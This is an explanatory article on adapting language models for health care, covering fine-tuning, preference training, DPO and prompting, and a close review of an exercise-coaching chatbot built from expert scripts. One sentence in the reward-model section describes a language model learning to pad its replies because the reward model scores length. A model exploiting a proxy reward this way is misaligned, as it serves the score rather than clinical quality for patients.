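# Expert Preference Data or Prompting: How Developers Adapt Language Models for Health Care

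## How preference training and prompting change what a model says

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one of the likely ones. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which the model's makers set by training it, first on a very large body of text and later on examples and judgments that turn it into an assistant. A hospital, health ministry or company that wants to use a language model with patients usually adapts an existing one, called the base model, instead of training its own from scratch.

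Developers adapt language models for health care in two main ways. They can fine-tune the base model, which means training it further, and they often pay physicians, nurses or therapists to write or judge answers for this training. They can also write the clinicians' knowledge into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the patient's question. Some authors use the two terms loosely, but only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, as Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding large language models for radiology*. Most of the practical differences between the two methods follow from this distinction.

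Suppose a patient writes to a clinic's chatbot: "My urine test showed white blood cells, but I feel fine. Do I have an infection? I still have antibiotics from last year." Answer A explains that white cells alone do not establish a urinary tract infection, asks about burning, urgency and fever, and advises the patient not to take the leftover antibiotics until someone at the clinic has replied. Answer B says that white cells are a sign of infection and that the leftover antibiotics should clear it up. Both answers are fluent and polite, and B offers a definite plan, but a clinician would rank A first. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the same distinction in one of their tests, counting a case description as an infection only if it mentioned both white cells in the urine and lower urinary tract symptoms.

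### What a clinician can supply

The clinician's view of the two answers can reach the model in several forms.

| Form | What the clinician provides for the urine question | Usual use |
|---|---|---|
| Example answer | A complete reply such as answer A | Training data, or a sample inside the prompt |
| Preference pair | Answers A and B, with the label "A is better" | Training data |
| Rubric | "Asks about symptoms: +5. Recommends leftover antibiotics: −8." | Grading answers, in testing and sometimes in training |
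| Written rule | "Do not call white cells in the urine an infection unless the patient reports symptoms." | An instruction in the prompt |

A written rule covers every patient with the same test result, but only if the clinician can put the reason into words. A preference label requires only a choice between replies, which helps when a physician finds one of two replies to an anxious patient plainly better but struggles to say why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), traces preference training to such hard-to-specify problems. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than example answers written from scratch. But the label "A is better" doesn't show whether the clinician objected to B's diagnosis, its advice on antibiotics or its length, so an algorithm needs many pairs to separate these reasons.

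### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers. The developer gathers questions together with the replies that clinicians want, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives those replies a higher probability. For a question x and an example answer of T tokens, training lowers the quantity

L_SFT = −Σ log π(token t | x, tokens 1 to t−1), summed over t = 1 to T.

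Here π is the probability the model assigns to each token of the example, given the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. If answer A continues "white cells alone do not" and the model gives "not" a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.6, it would add 0.51.

SFT trains the model token by token to reproduce the example, and its formula doesn't include answer B. A model could learn A's tone, length and vocabulary from hundreds of such replies and still be fairly likely to produce the sentence about leftover tablets, because nothing in the data marks that sentence as a mistake. In Lambert's comparison, preference training works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. It usually comes after SFT has taught the model the form of an answer.

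### Reward models and reinforcement learning

To train on "A is better than B", an algorithm needs a way to turn the label into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The letter w stands for the preferred ("winning") answer and l for the rejected ("losing") one. The terms r_w and r_l are their rewards, or quality scores, and σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A has a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 of 100 comparisons should favour A. Equal rewards give 0.5. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only their difference.

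The formula assumes that all judges share a single scale. If half the physicians prefer brief replies and half prefer thorough ones, the best-fitting difference in score is close to zero, and the model learns little from either group.

The older method uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. The developers first fine-tuned a model on example answers. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of its outputs, and finally used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

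A reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Its training lowers −log σ(r_w − r_l) across all the pairs, so that preferred answers come out with higher scores. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new answers and the algorithm raises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of a frozen starting copy, π_ref. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving. Without this penalty, the model can drift towards answers unlike any the judges saw, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Even with the penalty, the reward only approximates clinical quality. If physicians happened to prefer longer answers in the sample, the reward model may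 learn to score length, and the language model will then pad its replies.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, trains another large network during this stage to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one, then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

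### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from the objective above. For any given reward r(x, y) of an answer y to a question x, they take the known form of the best possible model:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

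In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies them up for answers with high reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the results add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question. Z(x) is identical for both, so it drops out, and what remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. The resulting loss for one preference pair, the core of direct preference optimization (DPO), is

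L_DPO = −log σ(β × (h_w − h_l)),

with h_w = log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) and h_l = log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)).

In the urine example, x is the patient's message, w is answer A and l is answer B. The term π(w | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of answer A, and π_ref(w | x) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives it. The reference model is normally the model after SFT. h_w measures how much more likely A has become since training began, and h_l measures the same for B. Log is the natural logarithm.

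At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, h_w has risen to +2 and h_l has fallen to −1. Answer A is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and B about 0.37 times as likely. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is 0.574, so the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554. Over an answer of 100 tokens, the +2 shift averages 0.02 per token, which makes each token only about 2% more likely.

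The next update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, in proportion to a weight of σ(−0.3) = 0.426, down from 0.5 at the start. If training had gone the wrong way, with h_w at −1 and h_l at +2, the loss would be 0.854 and the weight 0.574. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

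Training measures how much more or less likely each reply has become relative to the reference model, so how likely a reply was before training doesn't count. β scales these changes. With β = 0.5, the same values of +2 and −1 produce a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. To reach any given margin, a model trained with β = 0.1 has to move five times as far from the reference as one trained with β = 0.5, so a smaller β allows larger changes. Savage and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and used a separate set of cases to choose among them.

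The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' values. Values of −1 for A and −4 for B also give a margin of 0.3, although both answers have become less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to other replies, which no clinician has ranked, so a falling loss cannot replace a test in which clinicians read new answers.

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Developers can use these adapters with SFT or DPO, and they add no delay when the model answers.

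Lambert describes post-training as mostly elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already gained from its original training text. He no longer thinks this holds for the leading laboratories, whose later training stages have grown very large, but he expects it to remain true of lighter recipes that specialise a model. Most health projects use lighter training. If a base model was trained on medical textbooks, its training text probably contained the rule about white cells and symptoms many times. A few hundred pairs like A and B can make the model apply that rule reliably, but they are a poor way to teach it a local drug list.

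### How a prompt steers the same model

If adaptation mostly draws out what the model already contains, prompting can have some of the same effect, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. A sentence about symptoms placed before the patient's message makes answer A more likely in that conversation, and the effect ends when the sentence is removed.

Many chat systems separate the text into roles. The system role contains the developer's standing instructions, the user role the patient's message, and the assistant role the model's replies. For the urine question, a developer could write a system instruction telling the chatbot that it works for a primary care clinic, that white cells without symptoms are not enough to diagnose an infection, and that it must ask about burning, urgency and fever and never recommend leftover antibiotics.

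Developers can show a model what they want by including a few sample questions and replies in the prompt (few-shot prompting). These examples act as a small training set that the model processes again each time the prompt is used. Vahdati and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for the type of bleeding in a head scan report and includes two earlier reports, one correctly labelled as a subarachnoid haemorrhage and the other as a subdural haemorrhage. They advise choosing both typical and borderline cases, and note that larger models seem to gain more from examples, while some smaller ones have done better with none.

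In retrieval, a search program uses the patient's message to find a relevant passage in a guideline or formulary, then adds it to the prompt before the model responds. This suits information that changes or is missing from the base model's training data, such as a clinic's opening hours or the antibiotics that a national programme recommends this year. Models use such passages well up to a point. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, filled prompts with thousands of invented facts and asked five models about them. Recall stayed between 98% and 100% up to about 64,000 tokens, far more than a guideline chapter. At 128,000 tokens, one model, Claude Haiku, recalled only 38% of the facts from plain text but over 80% when the same facts came in other formats. None of the models made up facts missing from the text, but they declined to answer more often near their limits.

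Multi-step prompts break the work into steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the developer asks the model to write out its reasoning before the conclusion, so that a reader can check each step. A developer can also make separate calls to list the symptoms in the patient's message, apply the rule, draft the reply and check the draft for advice about old tablets. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) used a short chain of this kind on dental notes. The model first checked whether a sentence mentioned an item such as an allergy, and only then extracted it.

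A program can also write the prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop of automatic prompt optimization:

1. Start with a basic prompt and run it on a set of training questions with known answers.
2. Collect the questions that the model got wrong.
3. Give another model the current prompt and these failures, and ask it for revised versions.
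4. Score the new versions on a separate validation set and keep the best.
5. After a few rounds (at most three in this study), run the winner once on test questions that played no part in the selection.

The study used 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing between prompts. In the urine case, the failures would be replies with a diagnosis of infection for a patient without symptoms, and the new prompt would probably mention that case explicitly.

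Automatic prompt optimization can rival training. *GEPA* (2025) reports a prompt optimizer that beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks while using up to 35 times fewer trial answers. Researchers have since applied the approach to clinical text. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that optimized instructions and examples together to answer questions from patient records, and *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) applies prompt optimization to detecting wrong diagnoses planted in clinical narratives. Automatic optimization saves developers the work of wording the prompt, but it still needs scored answers, and for patient advice the scores have to come from clinicians.

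### Where prompts fail

Developers can use a prompt to select and order behaviours that a model already has and to add facts, but not to give a weak model an ability it lacks. Chuang and colleagues had ten small models write, test and refine their own prompts for extracting 19 kinds of information from dental notes, then evaluated them on 1,000 notes that dentists had annotated. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items found. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.780, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.326 and Mistral-7B 0.332 after the same procedure. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised Llama's score to 0.511 but lowered Mistral's to 0.267, so a poor base model also limits what training on examples can achieve.

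Even strong models often fail to follow every rule in a long list. Developers tend to add a rule after each bad answer, so the list grows. In another experiment, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid, and used a program to check whether the essays followed each rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. The best of the other four models followed all 80 rules in 2% of its essays. Changing the layout of the list did not help.

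In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used harder rules, including bans on particular letters and exact paragraph counts. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models she tested, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer. She found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, which explains why success fell so steeply as rules were added. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and fails independently, it follows all of ten rules 60% of the time and all of forty only 13%. Asking the model to plan first made no difference. Letting it correct itself, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules it could handle by one or two.

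It is uncertain how far these results apply to a clinic. Both tests date from the summer of 2026, and newer models may be able to follow more rules. The tests' rules also apply all at once, whereas most rules in a medical prompt are conditional. For example, rules about pregnancy or chest pain don't apply to a question about urine results. Still, models have similar trouble with long instructions from real applications. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected such instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each, and found that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. It recommends splitting the task into parts with shorter instructions, which, unlike planning, reduces the number of rules that apply at once.

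*Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) argues that there is a best number of rules for small models, because early rules fix common errors, while later ones cover rare cases and may conflict with earlier ones. Kutomanov's review *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites a test with 50-turn dialogues in which compliance with a single instruction fell by more than 11%, and compliance with several at once fell by more than 38%. The review also cites a warning about using language models to check compliance. With ten instructions, a model acting as judge passed 66% of the answers, while a program that checked them exactly passed 21%.

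The wording of both the developer's prompt and the patient's question also affects what a model says. Chuang and colleagues saw one model's F1 score range from 0.534 to 0.657 depending on which of its own generated prompts it used. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point difference between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model. For the more recent GPT-5, Kutomanov cites a score 18% below its usual result on a test that gave credit only when a model handled every close variant of a task. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variations and found that the steadier ones tended to contain technical terms from the field and explicit commands. By that finding, "ask about dysuria, urgency and fever" is a safer instruction than "be careful with urine results", but the study shows only an association, so developers still have to test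 prompts to find the best wording.

Developers can choose the prompt but can't control how patients write. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical exam questions. To keep only rewordings with the same clinical meaning, they used a program that tests whether two statements imply each other, then a language model as judge and an audit by a clinician. They tested 16 open-weight models. Some with medical fine-tuning were among the least likely to change their answers when a question was reworded, but others were not, and general models often did as well. Fine-tuning on medical data therefore doesn't reliably make a model's answers consistent across rewordings. The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers would change.

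### Inspection, revision, cost and access

A physician with no technical training can read the sentence about white cells in a prompt, object to it and suggest another. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* argues more generally that clinical prompts should be stable, auditable and maintainable. Reviewers can read the preference pairs used in training, but training makes small adjustments to a great many numbers, and reviewers can learn what those adjustments did only by testing the model's answers. Prompts need the same tests because models often miss a rule that is plainly stated. But when an answer is wrong, someone can read the prompt to see whether the instruction was missing or the model failed to follow it.

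A prompt is quicker to revise than a fine-tuned model. If a guideline changes, the developer can edit a sentence or swap the retrieved passage and rerun the tests the same day. To update a fine-tuned model, the team has to find or write new examples, remove the outdated ones, train again and then test. The computing may be the smallest part of this work. Using a single graphics processor and models with seven or eight billion weights, Savage and colleagues needed 20 minutes for 1,000 steps of SFT on a classification task and 50 minutes for DPO. For summaries, SFT took 50 minutes and DPO took 160. These figures leave out the clinicians' hours, which are a separate and often larger expense.

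Prompting costs more per use because the model has to process the instructions again with every question. A prompt of the average length in *AGENTIF* is roughly 2,300 tokens, so a service that handles 10,000 questions a day would process 23 million tokens of instructions daily, not counting the patients' own words. Worked examples and retrieved passages add more tokens, and each extra step in a chain of prompts requires another call to the model. In Eliav's measurements, a table took 37% more tokens than the same facts in plain lines. A fine-tuned model can work from a short prompt because the behaviour is in its weights, though someone has to pay to host it.

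Prompting needs no access to the weights and works with any model that a company offers over the internet. DPO needs the probabilities of whole answers under two versions of the model and the ability to change one of them, so the developer must either use an open-weight model or find a provider that runs the training as a service. A developer who switches to a better base model can reuse a prompt, though it may work less well, but can't reuse an adapter, which fits only the model it was trained on. In a study of grammar correction, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a prompt optimized for the small model Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.7 to 52.3, while a prompt optimized for Google's Gemini lowered it to 23.6.

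A developer can use both methods and base them on the same expert work. Chuang and colleagues used the same 200 annotated dental notes to generate and select prompts, build the examples for SFT and form the preference pairs for DPO. In each pair, the dentists' annotation was the preferred answer and the model's mistake was the rejected one.

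## A behaviour-change chatbot built twice from the same expert scripts

Unlike extracting an allergy from a dental note, which has one right answer, a counselling conversation can continue in many acceptable ways, and the order of the questions matters as well as their wording. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024) used the same expert scripts to prompt one chatbot and fine-tune another, both meant to encourage people to be more physically active. Participants gave the prompted version higher average ratings on all eight measures, and half of those differences were statistically significant. But the chatbots differed in more than the method, because the prompted one had the script in its prompt throughout the conversation, while the fine-tuned one had only what it had learned in training.

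### The experts' scripts

Fifteen experts in clinical and health psychology wrote the scripts, drawing on two established methods. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor brings out the client's own reasons for change, mainly through open questions and reflections (statements that restate or interpret the client's words), and avoids persuading or confronting. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought, such as the rule "I should exercise every day". The experts chose the topics together and then wrote the scripts individually. Three people who had not taken part said their thoughts aloud while reading the drafts, which showed the experts which passages were unclear.

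The finished set has 1,876 utterances on 26 topics, from nine utterances for the greeting to 130 for turning intentions into plans. It includes 501 therapeutic questions and 203 pieces of general advice. Each script is a tree that branches on the client's replies. In the topic on confidence, the chatbot asks how sure the client is, from 0 to 10, of reaching tomorrow's step goal. If the client says 7, it asks why not 5, which prompts the client to name reasons for being confident. It then asks what would raise the rating to 9. If the client doesn't know, the chatbot offers tips, such as splitting the goal into smaller pieces.

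### Four versions of the chatbot

Sun and colleagues compared four chatbots in their first study. Three of them used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Chatbot | Where the scripts were | How it produced the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | In the program | Followed a branch of the tree and gave the prewritten line |
| Unaligned GPT-4o | Nowhere | Wrote freely from a short prompt with its role, the topic and a definition of the topic |
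| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | In the training data | Wrote from the same short prompt, with weights adjusted to the scripts |
| Prompted GPT-4o | In the prompt | Wrote from a longer prompt with every dialogue path for the topic and rules for using them |

The rules in the longer prompt are based on breadth-first search, a computer science method that examines all the options on one level of a tree before going deeper. At each turn, the model must locate the conversation in the tree, examine the replies on the next level, and choose the one that best fits what the client just said. It must choose a path before exploring deeper branches. After the client's "7", the model therefore chooses among the scripted follow-ups to a rating, and the tips come later. If no branch matches, the model may adapt its reply but must stay close to the current branch.

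These limits are instructions, and nothing in the published prompt would block a reply from outside the tree, so they work only as far as GPT-4o follows them. It seems to have followed them well while still being able to answer people's questions. One participant found it "interesting" that the chatbot could answer a specific question and then return to the earlier conversation.

### Ratings from 43 participants

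Forty-three adults talked to all four chatbots in random order and filled in a questionnaire after each one. In this within-subjects design, a generous or harsh rater affects all four scores alike. The whole online session took 30 minutes, or less than eight minutes per chatbot, including the questionnaire.

The researchers also measured how much of the script each chatbot delivered. The rule-based version asked 98.8% of the scripted therapeutic questions, the prompted version 96.4%, the fine-tuned version 70.2% and the unaligned version 12.6%. Fine-tuning clearly increased how much of the script GPT-4o delivered. But only 71.4% of topics reached a natural conclusion with the fine-tuned chatbot, compared with 85.7% for the unaligned version and 97.6% for the prompted one. The fine-tuned chatbot probably missed some scripted questions because its conversations ended early.

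The participants' mean ratings, with 5 as the best score, were as follows. The last column compares the prompted and fine-tuned versions.

| Measure | Rule-based | Unaligned | Fine-tuned | Prompted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived adherence to motivational interviewing | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74 | 0.01 |
| Linguistic quality | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.90 | 0.02 |
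| Motivation to change | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 | 0.02 |
| Therapeutic alliance | 3.31 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.58 | 0.08 |
| Usability | 3.60 | 3.56 | 3.61 | 3.82 | 0.11 |
| Dialogue relevance | 3.26 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.54 |
| Empathy | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 | 0.67 |

The prompted version did significantly better on the first four measures. The two versions did not differ significantly in therapeutic alliance (the working bond between client and therapist), usability, relevance or empathy. Their mean scores for relevance and empathy were close. The prompted version scored more than 0.2 points higher on alliance and usability, but the study is too small to determine whether that difference is real.

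The paper's standard deviations don't help in judging these gaps. The questionnaire had only one item on motivation, and the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.00 on it for all four chatbots. That can't be the spread among 43 people whose answers averaged 3.42, so the figures may describe the spread between questionnaire items.

Sun and colleagues conclude that chatbots aligned with expert scripts outperformed both the rule-based and the unaligned ones, but their data support this only for the prompted chatbot. The fine-tuned chatbot scored significantly higher than the rule-based one only on empathy, and the same was true of the unaligned model, which had no scripts.

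### Following a script and interviewing well

The share of scripted questions measures how closely a chatbot follows these particular scripts. The unaligned model had never received them, so it could match a question only by chance, and its 12.6% is weak evidence of its skill as an interviewer. Participants rated it 3.13 for motivational interviewing, the same as the rule-based chatbot, which asked nearly every scripted question.

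Other research has found that models can interview competently without a script. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, gave ten models a detailed prompt about the method and had them write the counsellor's turns in 96 constructed conversations. Two trained coders, who didn't know which model or person had written the turns, scored them with a manual used to assess human counsellors. Eight of the ten models reached at least the manual's "fair" threshold on all four main measures. The best three also did well on transcripts of 34 real sessions with patients who used alcohol, tobacco or other drugs. They outscored the psychiatrist who had led those sessions, although the researchers warn that this may be an artefact of the manual, which gives credit for an elaborate reflection but not for a well-timed "yeah".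 Because each model wrote one turn at a time into a fixed conversation, the test doesn't show that it could lead a whole session.

Jha and colleagues suggest that a simple prompt may be one reason GPT-4o scored poorly in another study. Sun's unaligned chatbot also had a simple prompt. A developer without scripts could have given it a page of guidance on reflections and open questions, but Sun's study doesn't show how much of the gap that would have closed.

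Another weakness of the adherence measure is that it relied on participants' judgments. They judged statements such as "The chatbot helped me feel hopeful about changing my behavior", which someone might agree with after any pleasant conversation. Ratings of linguistic quality also correlated positively with most of the other ratings, which could be because people who liked a chatbot rated it higher on everything.

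Expert coding can reveal differences that participants' ratings do not. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) reports a test in which 18 adults talked to a prompted Llama model, a newly trained human coach and a rule-based chatbot. An expert who coded the transcripts found a median of 0.84 reflections per question for the Llama model, 0.62 for the coach and 0.25 for the chatbot. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly. The comparison is exploratory because it had one coder and so few participants, but it is a reason not to read 3.74 against 3.31 as a difference in professional skill.

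### Choosing a strategy before writing the reply

The prompted chatbot needed the full scripts, which the experts had to write. In their second study, Sun and colleagues tested a version that needed fewer scripted lines. It follows earlier work by Sun, Tang and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies*.

The new version makes two calls to a language model for each turn. In the first, the model reads the conversation and predicts the best next strategy: a question, a reflection or advice. In the second, it writes the reply. For a question or advice, it retrieves a line that the experts wrote and rephrases it to suit the conversation. It writes reflections freely, so the experts don't have to script them in advance. If a client says, "I meant to walk after work, but I was exhausted," the first call might return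 "reflection", and the chatbot could reply that the client had wanted to walk but had no energy left after work. The researchers left reflections open because they considered them less risky than questions and advice, which steer the client more directly.

This chatbot used only the 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice, or 704 of the 1,876 utterances (37.5%). It did not need the scripted reflections or the branching paths. Nobody measured how much of the experts' time this would save. Good questions may take longer to write than reflections, which would make the saving smaller than the utterance count suggests. But the count also leaves out the work of designing the branching paths, so the saving could be larger.

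Predicting the strategy was difficult. On AnnoMI, a public set of counselling dialogues labelled by experts, GPT-4 chose the labelled strategy 50.0% of the time without examples, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o did so 63.6% of the time. On a second set, in which one utterance can have several labels, GPT-4 reached 33.6% and the fine-tuned GPT-4o 47.2%. Sun and colleagues consider this accuracy acceptable because more than one strategy may suit the same moment.

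Fine-tuning did better on this step, although some of the gain may come from the change of base model. Kermani, Perez-Rosas and Metsis (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of LLM Strategies for Mental Health Text Analysis*, found a larger gap in the same direction. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3 model classified emotions with 91% accuracy and mental health conditions with 80%, while prompting and retrieval reached 40% to 68%. However, choosing one label from a fixed list is a much narrower task than holding a conversation, and it is well suited to training on large sets of labelled examples.

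Twenty-one adults took part in the ten-day second study. Everyone used the rule-based chatbot for five days and a GPT-4o chatbot for the other five, in varied order. The GPT-4o chatbot used the fully scripted prompt for one group and the strategy-first prompt for the other. No one used a fine-tuned chatbot, so this study provides no evidence on how prompting compares with training.

The two GPT-4o versions received nearly the same ratings. Perceived adherence to motivational interviewing was 3.83 with the full scripts and 3.90 with the reduced ones (p = 0.73), and empathy was 3.54 and 3.70 (p = 0.63). Over five days, motivation rose from 3.74 to 4.13 with the full scripts and 4.14 with the reduced ones, but it also rose to 4.07 with the rule-based chatbot. Daily step counts rose with both GPT-4o versions and fell for most of the period with the rule-based chatbot.

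Sun and colleagues read the similar ratings as evidence that the reduced scripts work as well as the full ones. That is plausible, but a comparison between two groups of about ten people would reliably detect only a large difference. The fully scripted version significantly outperformed the rule-based chatbot on five of seven measures, while the strategy-first version did so on two, empathy and usability. The step counts are encouraging and don't depend on opinion, but how much ten people walk over a few days can vary for many reasons, including the weather.

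### A script in the prompt and a script in the weights

In the first study, the prompted and fine-tuned chatbots faced different tasks. The prompted model was given the scripted question at every turn. The fine-tuned model was given the conversation and the topic's name and definition, and had to produce the question from its weights. SFT trains the model to produce each scripted line after the conversation that preceded it in the training data. When a client says something the experts didn't anticipate, the conversation no longer matches the training data, and the model can lose its place in the branching script. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may have captured the branching structure poorly and adapted badly to remarks outside the script.

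Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied this difference under controlled conditions by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, the sentences named fictional celebrities and then described them, and the model had to supply the name from a description. It was almost always right when the sentences were in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on them, because it tended to give names that it had learned to produce in other sentences. The model also did better with prompting in preliminary experiments on an invented mathematical procedure, which is closer to following a script, especially when there were few examples.

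The same researchers improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training material in its prompt and write out rephrasings and inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often worked as well as putting the material in the prompt, and sometimes better. For the exercise chatbot, a developer could have GPT-4o play through each tree hundreds of times with simulated clients who interrupt, change the subject or answer vaguely, then train on the conversations that the experts approve. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on the scripts themselves, so their result applies to a fairly basic form of training.

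The unaligned chatbot was also a prompted model, and it did no better than the rule-based one on most measures, so it was the expert material in the prompt that helped. The study therefore supports putting a script in the prompt when the conversation has to follow it and the script is short enough to fit. An average topic here has 72 utterances, which is probably far below the length at which the models in Eliav's tests began to miss facts. The study did not test a fine-tuned model with the script in its prompt, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning damaged the conversation or the model merely lacked the text it needed.

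### The amount and kind of training

The paper doesn't report the training settings or how many training examples the researchers made from the scripts. But 1,876 utterances on 26 topics is a small source, and many paths through a tree share the same opening lines. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues used 2,000 whole conversations. They had GPT-4 rewrite existing Chinese counselling dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing, removed poor replies by hand, and fine-tuned three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. Two trained raters compared 30 simulated sessions with 30 real ones. The models' overall scores came close to those of the real sessions, but the models gave fewer reflections per question and fewer complex reflections, which add meaning to what the client has said.

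A counselling style may be easier to teach through fine-tuning than an exact sequence of questions, since a model can show the style in any conversation without recalling a particular line. But Hu and colleagues don't establish how much the fine-tuning contributed. Their raters coded only the fine-tuned models and the real sessions, so the same models might have scored just as well with a good prompt instead of fine-tuning.

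Sun and colleagues also used only example dialogues, without preference training, so their results don't show how DPO would have performed. They could have built preference pairs from their material by marking the scripted next question as better than a reply in which the fine-tuned model skipped it or ended the topic early, the mistakes that remained after SFT. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) describes a related method for motivational interviewing. It simulates conversations, looks ahead to how they would continue after different replies, and uses the resulting preferences for DPO. It repeats this with each improved model, so the training data don't depend on a fixed set of dialogues.

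### Volunteers and patients

The participants in both studies were paid adults who spoke fluent English. Most were under 35, and nearly half of those in the first study had a master's degree or doctorate. The researchers didn't select them for illness or inactivity. Such people can judge whether a chatbot is clear and pleasant to talk to, but a few minutes of use is a weak test of whether it would help someone with depression or diabetes who has given up on exercise several times.

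Therabot, a mental health chatbot built on expert-written dialogues, has had a more demanding test. Its developers needed three years and more than 100 people to write the scenarios and responses, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell by 51% among participants with depression who used Therabot. The trial shows that a chatbot built on extensive expert dialogue can help people who need treatment, but it didn't test the same dialogues in a prompt.

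Heinz and colleagues also give an idea of how much supervision patients may need. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. Sun and colleagues didn't compare how often their prompted and fine-tuned chatbots gave unsafe replies. A clinic would need that comparison before choosing between them, because the prompted version's higher engagement would matter little if it handled a crisis worse.

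## Small models on clinical tasks: where example answers suffice and where preference pairs help

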